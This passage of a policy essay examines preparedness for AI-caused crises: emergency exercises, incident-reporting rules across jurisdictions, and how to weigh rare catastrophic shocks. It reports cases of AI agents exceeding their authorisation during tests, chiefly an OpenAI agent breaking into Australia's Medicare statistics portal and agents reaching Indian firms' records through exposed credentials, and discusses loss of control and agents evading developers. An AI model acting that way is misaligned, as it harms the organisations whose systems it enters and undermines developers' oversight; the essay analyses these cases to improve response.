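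Better evidence would be hard to get. Major emergencies are rare, and researchers can't choose at random which cities will rehearse for one. Organisations that exercise often may also be better run in other ways, so they might have responded better even without the exercises.

The Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, which killed 22 people, offers mixed evidence on whether exercises help. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health staff who had responded to it, and those who had taken part in earlier exercises tended to feel better prepared, though that is their own judgement. The public inquiry found that in a counter-terrorism exercise the year before, the police duty officer in charge of the early response had become overloaded, and communication with the other emergency services had suffered. The force did not fix this. On the night of the bombing the duty officer was overloaded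 again and did not tell the fire and ambulance services that he had declared a terrorist attack in progress. Firefighters reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion.

The exercise had identified the weak point a year in advance, and it made no difference. This shows how little an exercise can achieve without follow-up, though it doesn't prove that acting on one would save lives.

### Exercises for AI shocks

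CISA held the US government's first AI security tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a fictional security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, held that September at Scale AI in San Francisco, covered a fictional incident in financial services.

CISA used the two exercises to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook is voluntary and mostly covers how companies and the government should tell each other about an incident. CISA did not publish a detailed account of what participants got wrong, so outsiders cannot judge how well the playbook addresses those mistakes. The playbook also concentrates on attacks against AI systems, whereas in July 2026 the AI system was the attacker and the company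 that owned it was the one others needed to reach.

The Institute for Security and Technology's two exercises in 2025, on loss of control at an AI laboratory, more closely resembled what happened at OpenAI. Its conclusion that monitoring lagged behind the models seems more credible after July 2026, but the institute had no power to make a laboratory act on it.

Britain's National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 is sometimes mentioned alongside these exercises, but it is an internal review of preparedness for every kind of emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), officials compared 23 response capabilities with the worst cases they think reasonable to plan for. For the first time, a dedicated team also looked for weaknesses in the assessment. The Cabinet Office says the government is dealing with the "systemic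 findings" but does not say what they are.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call the assessment the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a slow-moving pressure and not as a possible emergency. The criticism is fair, but the register does cover several possible effects of an AI shock, including cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and the failure of digital systems. A planner who trusts the second premise would say that this coverage is enough for most of the response. It would not include finding and stopping a runaway agent.

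A published list of weaknesses would help attackers, which is a good reason for secrecy. In 2009, some American officials similarly worried that publishing bank stress test results might start a run on the weakest banks. The promise of Treasury capital made publication much safer. The British government intends to have panels of independent outside experts examine preparedness for the largest risks, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis describes these panels as a response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The panels could check follow-up without publishing every gap, provided they can say publicly when a department has done nothing.

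### "Day after" planning at the AI companies

AI companies have been rehearsing too, partly for a different problem, public revolt. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic event. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

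The planning covers the public and political reaction more than the response to the attack. According to Curi, the executives know that regulation cannot pass now but want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after an attack, and they are mainly educating members of Congress. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly and to struggle because the economy now depends so much on AI investment. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published findings.

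Briefing legislators before a crisis is sensible, and companies may be running technical drills that Curi did not hear about. But a hospital would learn more from knowing whether a developer had practised cutting off a swarm of agents at three in the morning, and how long it took. After July 2026, OpenAI has more reason than most developers to publish this information.

No regulator can currently order an AI company to run such a drill and publish its shortcomings, as the Federal Reserve did with the banks. Lord Oates raised a version of this idea at the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee (2026) in July, when he asked whether the stress tests that financial firms must run held lessons for cyber resilience elsewhere. The security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, replied that there are always lessons to learn but for now the government wanted to proceed voluntarily, according to the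 uncorrected transcript. Her colleague Roger Hargreaves, who runs the government's civil contingencies work, said that companies had become much more interested in resilience since the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. Warnings had made less impression on them than seeing the damage. An exercise might persuade some companies with less harm.

### Rehearsing the wrong crisis

Both sides of the debate largely support exercises. Wasil and colleagues, who fear severe risks from AI, want regular emergency drills and want officials to update their plans based on the results. Among those who think past lessons transfer, Chatham House recommends more scenario exercises, and Zhang and colleagues include rehearsals based on past incidents in their Chinese framework. Exercises would also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience.

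The critics' main reservation is that an exercise rehearses the scenario its designers imagined. The American government once used 15 national planning scenarios to decide what responders needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of them were about terrorism, which skewed the list of needs towards that threat. Britain's influenza plan had the same problem. Scenarios also go out of date, and those about AI will probably do so faster. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the American set, written in the mid-2000s, still influenced planning long after the threats had changed.

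Planners also tend to prepare for one crisis at a time. In November the National Resilience Committee reported that many British plans cover a single emergency and not several at once, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. The committee also called the planning untested, according to The National, as cited in UA.News' *Lords urge Britain to update crisis planning*. That seems too strong for pandemics, since in 2025 Britain held Exercise Pegasus, which the Cabinet Office calls the country's largest pandemic exercise ever. But the full report on Pegasus is not due until this winter, about a year after the exercise.

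People who think the lessons transfer can answer much of the reservation by writing scenarios around effects rather than causes. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Greg Notch, a security company's chief technology officer, calls the idea "far-fetched" in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. A hospital can rehearse a week without the internet whichever of them is right. Mengesha and colleagues offer a little support for this approach. They rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI scenarios, and the ability to mobilise institutions quickly and act with other countries was useful in most of the scenarios. They did the rating themselves and treat the results as provisional.

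An exercise for the people who would have to stop the source of a shock also needs to include an AI company and some surprises. The organisers might withhold the cause, have the company refuse to act, or let the AI agents come back after everyone thinks they have gone.

Guessing the scenario correctly doesn't guarantee preparedness either. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials held Exercise Alice, a discussion of an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. Participants asked for work on quarantine and a better contact-tracing system, but Britain still lacked such a system in early 2020.

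Britain plans a national exercise in 2027 that will simulate an attack on the country. As part of it, the organisers could phone an AI company in the middle of the night and publish how long it took to answer.

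## Incident reporting and information-sharing

An exercise could time how long an AI company takes to answer a call from a government, but governments can be slow to respond too. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, to say that one of OpenAI's models had found a way into a government website. Nobody at the agency read the email for a day and a half. The model had got in almost three months earlier.

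People with very different views of AI want better incident reporting, and cybersecurity and aviation have decades of practice to copy. Whether that practice transfers to AI depends on who must report to whom.

### Regulators, peers and victims

In the invented attack on forty hospitals, the first hospital to lose its pharmacy system might file a report with its regulator. The regulator would use the report to count incidents, investigate and change the rules, so it has to be accurate but can arrive days later. The hospital might also warn security teams at other hospitals, giving them the address the false emails came from. This warning has to go out quickly, but it can be incomplete and need not name the hospital.

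Direct notice can alert victims to harm they have not noticed. For example, the AI company might find in its records that the agents had also collected passwords at a forty-first hospital, where everything still seemed to work. Even if the company filed a complete report with its regulator, that hospital might not be told.

### What cybersecurity and aviation do

American industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres after a presidential directive of 1998, and the banks' centre opened the next year. Members report signs of an attack, such as a malicious file or a suspicious address, and the centre passes them on, usually without naming the member. The system is voluntary, and a small hospital may have nobody free to read the warnings. It also needs legal protection for those who share. A 2015 law shielded companies from some lawsuits over what they shared, but Congress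 let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

Researchers who find a software flaw follow a different practice, called vulnerability disclosure. They tell the maker privately, give it time to fix the flaw (commonly 90 days), and then publish. OpenAI and PHP's developers did this before their October announcement. Secrecy makes sense here because publishing early would help attackers.

Reports to regulators have become faster. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires a bank to notify its supervisor within four hours of classing a computer incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it. Indian rules from 2022 give organisations six hours. Both sets of rules place the duty on the organisation under attack.

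In aviation, the country where an accident happens must notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and they can send experts to join the investigation. International rules limit the investigation's purpose to preventing accidents and keep it separate from questions of blame. Airlines must also carry flight recorders, so investigators' evidence does not depend on an airline's willingness to share it.

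The aviation industry learned to share reports of near misses after a disaster. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of such near misses. NASA runs it and removes the names, so the regulator that could punish a pilot does not learn who filed the report. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

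### Why firms stay silent

A company that admits a breach may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and a warning to peers mostly helps its competitors. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which is meant to reward researchers who report flaws, and did not tell the victims or regulators for a year. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

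An AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system has the same reasons to stay silent, and also has to admit that it was the intruder. If the victim hasn't noticed, the developer may be the only one who knows. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can also give developers a reason not to look for intrusions. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of agent runs, and a company that skipped such a review would have had nothing to report.

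Australia's response could both encourage companies to report incidents and discourage them from doing so. The government's review of the case recommends considering compulsory reports with deadlines and exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review also suggests a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The offence might make developers more careful, but their lawyers would treat every report as possible evidence for the prosecution unless the law limited its use. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address this.

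OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome compulsory rules, and conceded that they now decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about an incident, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A common rule would help them, since a company that reports its incidents looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet.

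### The AI rules and what the EU postponed

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases an appropriate authority, such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
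| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a large developer's model | 72 hours | State authorities | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk AI system, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Due August 2026; in practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
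| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Published July 2025; the duties behind it became enforceable on 2 August 2026 |

Zhang and colleagues compare three of these rules and see a growing international consensus on emergency preparedness. They point out that reporting an incident under the EU code is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who do not sign it must show another way of meeting the AI Act's binding duties.

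The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Omnibus moved the EU's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety laws, such as machinery. Article 73 binds the providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until those dates. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

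All four rules send the report to a public authority, and none sets a deadline for telling the victim.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent running without the safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the national health statistics institute. It then got the Medicare statistics portal's server to carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

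| Stage | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Watching what agents do while they run |
| From the record to the email of 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline that starts at discovery |
| From the email to the portal going offline on 15 September | 5½ days | A contact point that somebody watches at all hours |

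OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later conceded that the company should have been much faster, and said that some governments expect a deep analysis while others want to know at once. He promised to alert Singapore's authorities as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but committed to no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Requiring AI companies to send an incomplete first report and correct it later, as European banks do, would remove most of the conflict between speed and depth.

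Lehane compared the norms he wants with those for reporting software vulnerabilities, which may be the wrong model. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox where the public sends tips about flaws. Staff missed the email on the Thursday it arrived, found it in Friday's sweep and began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real. That pace is reasonable for an outsider's tip about a flaw nobody has used, but an intruder had already used this one, so the agency needed to start looking for traces immediately. A familiar procedure did transfer in this case, but it slowed the response because it was meant for flaws that had not yet been used.

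Each of the rules in the table would have missed the case. SB 53 covers OpenAI, but nobody was hurt, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived its developer. The RAISE Act had not taken effect. Article 73 would not have applied to a test in Australia even without the postponement. The EU code's five-day deadline is the closest fit, but it would apply only if the EU's rules covered the test and regulators counted the intrusion as a serious breach. Australian officials rated its impact as low. Any report under the code would have gone to Brussels.

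If the developer had been required to tell the victim within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would have learned of the incident roughly four weeks sooner. Australia would still have waited nearly eight weeks, because a deadline can't start until someone at the developer knows about it.

The government had its own reasons for discretion. On 18 September the agency's security chief texted the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose what it called "a new kind of cyber incident". The government now wants to bring a law to parliament in 2027 that would make rapid notification compulsory, with penalties. It has not yet said which incidents or companies the law would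 cover.

### What CERT-In found in India

India's six-hour rule for reporting incidents fails when the organisation that must report does not know about the incident. On 15 October the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, said that several AI developers had told it their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan (2026), in *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation*, reports that the agents read business records, including personal data, using passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. The six hours start when an organisation notices an incident, and none of these organisations had noticed, so the deadline never started for them.

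CERT-In did not name the developers, the models or the victims, and a New Indian Express column by two Indian AI specialists notes that it also did not say what became of the data. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether the developers took days or months to come forward. The column proposes extending the six-hour rule to any developer whose model reaches an outside system in India. That would have settled what triggers a report in this case, and it is simpler than the American definitions because it doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt. CERT-In has so far only advised developers to notify it and the affected organisation promptly, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*.

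The advisory worked better as a warning to peers. It described how the agents had got in, so other organisations could act on it without knowing who the victims were. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* lists weaknesses that security teams have known about for years, such as exposed passwords and cloud accounts with too many permissions. CERT-In also described a separate criminal campaign in which attackers with AI tools cut the time from break-in to damage from days to a few hours. At that speed, a warning that goes unread for a day may come too late to prevent the damage.

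Outsiders can sometimes detect incidents that a developer misses or keeps to itself, if the agents' activity is conspicuous enough. The New Indian Express also describes how, in early October, independent researchers traced a fleet of agents, reportedly part of a test, that had made more than 2,600 attempts to take data from the Chinese mapping service Amap.

### When an incident should cross a border

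The Medicare case involved an American company and an Australian portal, with no agreed reporting route between them. A few months earlier, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) had proposed tests for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response. Most of the team worked at the AI governance taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit.

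Eight criteria form a flowchart. The first questions are whether the incident is in scope and whether it belongs to a short list of threats that call for immediate action. If it isn't on the list, the next questions are how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders and whether any damage is irreversible. The outcome is escalation, in which countries act together; an alert, which passes on information or offers help; or no action.

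Gomez and colleagues borrow the design of other industries' thresholds more than their numbers, leaving the values open so that governments with different tolerances for risk can use the same questions. The alert draws most on aviation, where countries share lessons without assigning blame. It is meant partly to tell other developers that a safeguard has failed somewhere, the kind of warning United did not give TWA. Gomez and colleagues also draw on financial firms' early experience with DORA for a lesson about making rules usable. DORA's thresholds are simple enough for a tired employee to check. An incident that hits a bank's critical services counts as major if, for example, it affects more than 100,000 customers and costs more than €100,000. The AI Act, by contrast, counts an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that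 anyone could apply that test under time pressure.

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten documented incidents and on variations of them, and found two further problems in the existing laws. SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reports only once harm is confirmed. A developer that discovers the theft of its model, or realises that the model has given somebody expert help with a biological weapon, usually cannot see what happens next, so it cannot confirm the harm until too late. Gomez and colleagues would require developers to report such events at once, and to do the same when an AI system has evaded its developer's control. The laws also treat each incident separately. For example, each of the Indian intrusions may have looked minor alone, but together they showed agents using the same kinds of exposed password across several organisations.

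By their criteria, the Medicare intrusion would probably have led at least to an alert, because Australia needed records that only OpenAI held. It might have led to escalation, if an agent that hacks a foreign government's website during a test counts as evading control. That is a generous reading of evasion, and officials could fairly answer that a low-impact breach doesn't need a response from several governments. The ten incidents were also already in a public database, so the trial offers little evidence about incidents that stay hidden. Developers may see no sign of some of these. Gomez and colleagues cite a Russian influence campaign that left no signal in any developer's systems and was uncovered by intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors.

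### Agreement, and who can act on a report

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with widely different beliefs about AI can agree on their no-regret measures, which include adverse event reporting. They say these people can support more transparency about risks without compromising. They want reports mainly because they find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. They also warn that the best-known public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. People who fear loss of control want reports mostly as a warning. Toner's complaint after the Hugging Face attack, that no policy obliged anyone to tell the government, comes from that side.

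Reports collected for statistics and reports meant to raise an alarm need different triggers. Statistics need many reports, including routine ones, and these can arrive a month later. An alarm needs a few reports within hours, some of them about events inside a laboratory that have hurt nobody. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to dangers before a model's release, so the camps seem less likely to disagree about reporting these laboratory events than they did before. Compulsory reporting of near misses would also help to test Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that AI's dangers will become apparent gradually.

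An incident report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Services Australia responded competently once it began. Its testers confirmed the flaw on 15 September, it told the national signals intelligence agency at 5.26 that afternoon, and the portal was offline by six. The AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to understand why an agent had done this, was told on 19 September, after a ministerial adviser suggested contacting it because "we will get asked when they were advised". Information Age's account suggests that Services Australia needed no special knowledge of AI to protect its own server, which supports the case that lessons from past crises transfer. But it needed OpenAI's help to find out whether the same agent had been anywhere else, and had to wait for a call with the company's San Francisco team.

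California's Office of Emergency Services would be in a weaker position. It can receive a report that a model has escaped its developer's control, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a shutdown. New York and Brussels will be better placed if they employ people who can read an agent's logs. Dr Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked about his government's proposals, "Where are those people in the plan?" Gomez and colleagues warn that defining an incident too broadly would overwhelm the people who have to respond.

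AI also has no equivalent of the air accident investigator, who has a right to the flight recorder. A UN scientific panel found that evidence about the Hugging Face attack was spread across several organisations, so no single company's records could show the whole attack. The Indian columnists want investigators who can interpret developers' logs without relying on the developers. Until a country has such investigators, its regulator will mostly know what the company chooses to tell it.

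Victims also need to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. After the Medicare case, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered every part of the government to list its systems by March 2027 and look for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Services Australia took an old statistics portal offline within an hour of telling the signals agency, and by the next day its executives were discussing how to retire it.

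## What "most" leaves out

The intrusion into the Medicare portal did little damage, and Services Australia could shut the server down without knowing much about AI. Many AI shocks may be similar. But the claim that past lessons apply to most AI shocks is about the number of shocks, and a few very large ones could do more harm than all the others combined. A country's plans could therefore work for almost every shock and still leave it exposed to most of the harm.

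### A thousand invented shocks

Suppose AI causes 1,000 shocks. Of these, 990 cost $10 million each, less than half of what Arup lost to a fake video call. Nine cost $1 billion each. The last one costs $100 billion, about as much as one of the worst American hurricanes, perhaps because hospitals, banks and the people who would normally rescue them all depended on the same AI model. Suppose too that existing plans, with some adaptation, can handle every shock except that one.

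The plans then cover 999 of 1,000 shocks, or 99.9%. The 990 small shocks come to $9.9 billion and the nine larger ones to $9 billion, so the plans cover $18.9 billion of the $118.9 billion total, or about 16%.

That calculation treats the $100 billion shock as certain. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, its expected loss (its size multiplied by its probability) is $10 billion, and the plans cover about 65% of expected losses. The table shows the result for other probabilities.

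| Chance of the $100 billion shock | Its expected loss | Share of all expected losses that the plans cover |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $100 billion | 16% |
| One in four | $25 billion | 43% |
| One in ten | $10 billion | 65% |
| One in a hundred | $1 billion | 95% |
| One in a thousand | $0.1 billion | 99.5% |

The plans are the same in every row and cover at least 99.9% of the shocks. Two officials could agree about every outage, fraud and market crash on the list and still disagree about whether the country is well prepared, because one puts the chance of the worst case at one in a thousand and the other at one in four.

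The share of losses that existing plans cover also depends on the number of ordinary shocks. Jackson writes in his RAND paper on national AI strategy that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the environment. With 9,900 small shocks instead of 990, the plans would cover about 52% of losses even if the worst shock were certain. If ordinary incidents become common enough, existing plans could cover most of the harm as well as most of the shocks.

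The example also oversimplifies by treating plans as either working or failing. Paper forms and offline backups would save lives in a $100 billion shock too. If existing plans reduced its cost by only a tenth, they would save $10 billion, slightly more than a country would save by preventing all 990 small shocks.

### Putting a number on the worst case

The dispute therefore depends heavily on how likely the worst case is. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can say, at least when the worst case is AI wiping out humanity. Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examines estimates of that risk and concludes that governments should not base policy on them.

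They ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can use physics and the record of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur. AI forecasters have no comparable theory or record of disasters, so they have to rely on personal judgement.

Those judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures close to zero.

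Forecasters' track records do not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet under one common scoring method, the other would need to make something like 100 million forecasts before they could be expected to score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

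Their objection is weaker for smaller disasters. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that cyber intrusions are common enough to provide statistics and follow steps that analysts can trace. An estimate for a $100 billion cyberattack would be rough but have some basis. Forecasters have no such statistics for a loss of control on that scale. The objection is therefore strongest for the kind of shock that existing plans are least likely to cover.

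Lohn also thinks a single probability is a poor tool when people mostly don't know how something works. He cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a more worried group put it at 25%. (The table above uses the same two figures, though for a much smaller disaster.) He suggests reporting two numbers, and explains them with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this figure "belief". As many as four in six could have one, since only two are known to be blank, and he calls this figure "plausibility". The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance.

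An official might similarly conclude that the $100 billion shock has a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 50%. If these are the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, existing plans cover between 27% and 95% of expected losses. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always valid limits when experts contradict one another. The 27% to 95% range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 65%, but the official cannot determine from it how much to spend.

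### Leaving the worst case out is also a bet

Because Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers, they want policies that do not depend on them, such as the no-regret measures in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. There they put catastrophic misalignment in a separate class of "speculative" risks, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements removed the doubt. But the astronomers had seven years to take those measurements, and nobody can promise that research will settle the question about AI before a very capable system is running.

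A commenter on the earlier essay raised a related objection. If the probabilities are so uncertain, the commenter asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? The commenter agreed that a policy should be worth having if the risk is negligible, but thought the same should hold if the risk is high.

The AI Futures Project argues that policymakers should not label some risks speculative and then give them low priority, and that they should prepare for risks that are not immediate. It criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for using cautious institutions such as hospitals to estimate how fast AI will spread, because the most aggressive users will set the pace. The same criticism applies to large shocks, which are more likely to start with the most careless company than with a typical one. The median outcome that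 Narayanan and Kapoor describe does not show how bad the worst outcomes could be.

They fairly answer the charge that they would ignore the danger. "Our view isn't that they should do nothing," they write of governments in the earlier essay. They mainly oppose restrictions on AI development, because these limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they think whoever proposes such limits should bear the burden of proof. That argument does not count against preparing a response, because a rehearsed plan for containing a runaway AI system costs money but restricts nobody until somebody uses it.

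Officials who decide not to prepare are also making a judgement about probability. Suppose a plan for the $100 billion shock would cost $500 million and reduce the loss by a fifth, or $20 billion. The plan is worth its cost if the shock has more than a 2.5% chance of happening. If the plan cost only $20 million, that threshold would be 0.1%. Officials do not need an exact probability, only a view about whether it is above the threshold, which is easier to form when the plan is cheap.

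This kind of reasoning can be taken too far. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite loss outweighs everything else. Someone who counts extinction as an infinite loss can justify any sacrifice to make it less likely. The calculation above avoids this problem only because the loss in it is finite.

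Governments already make such bets, sometimes routinely. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can give a sound probability for an AI disaster, officials also have no sound basis for excluding one as too unlikely.

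### What the worst cases would require

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid the argument about likelihood. They think officials can work out what a government would have to do in a scenario much more easily than they can estimate how likely the scenario is. For example, officials could ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers today, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the computers shut down.

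Their August 2026 pilot covers four threats: biological attacks that use AI, cyberattacks that use AI, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each threat, they looked for scenarios across the eight combinations of three factors, such as whether somebody intended the outcome. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI model the public is already using.

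For each capability and scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario call for this capability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The raters also scored how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do to others.

In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They included only severe threats, and when several scenarios fitted the same combination, they usually chose the worst. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about the 990 small shocks in the invented example, or about how likely any scenario is. The raters also had to imagine a competent government, and Britain's experience in 2020 shows how far a real government can fall short of its reputation.

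With those limits in mind, the ratings are roughly what people who think lessons from past crises transfer would expect. Raters judged that a government could use several capabilities without special preparation in the cyber and biological scenarios, because existing institutions could do some of the work. They were much more pessimistic about loss of control and concentration of power. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. But even in the cyber scenarios the gap was large, and across all four threats the raters thought that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation.

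Some loss-of-control scenarios also required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios required few. A response with many essential parts is more likely to fail. If each part works nine times out of ten, and the parts fail independently, a response with three essential parts succeeds about 73% of the time, and one with 12 succeeds about 28% of the time.

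Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". That is probably too stark, since a government that could detect an escaped AI system but not stop it could still warn hospitals to disconnect their networks. But the finding is still a problem for the claim that plans need only adapting, because an agency can benefit from each small improvement to an outage plan, while a plan for loss of control might be of little use until nearly all of it was ready.

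The pilot's results are more encouraging for coordination. Mengesha and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which capabilities a government should build, including one that favours measures useful in many futures and one that insures against the worst case. Mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. A government could therefore start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. The two steps Mengesha and colleagues suggest would cost little: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which AI companies and foreign regulators its officials already know and trust.

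Coordination did badly under a rule that counted only measures that could change the course of the crisis without severely harming others. Mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI model already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination is useful in most crises because it helps people do other things, but somebody still has to be able to stop the crisis at its source. Scenarios that threatened human survival required the same capabilities as a global catastrophe, plus the ability to contain computing power, models, models in public use and infrastructure.

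This shows a weakness in relying only on no-regret measures. A policymaker who chooses only what helps in every future will tend to choose coordination, reporting and early warning, and could easily leave out the means of containing a runaway system because they might never be needed.

### Harm that does not end with the response

An ordinary playbook ends with restoring services and learning from what happened. It is based on the assumptions that the harm stops once responders contain the crisis and that they can repair much of the damage. Both assumptions held for the CrowdStrike outage, since computers worked normally again once technicians deleted the faulty file. They also hold for most trading halts, because an exchange can reopen the market.

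Some AI harms could continue on their own or be impossible to undo. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall all the copies. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that the risks of such models then spread "internationally and irreversibly". Responders could not undo the release, so they would have to strengthen the defences of every likely target against people who had the model.

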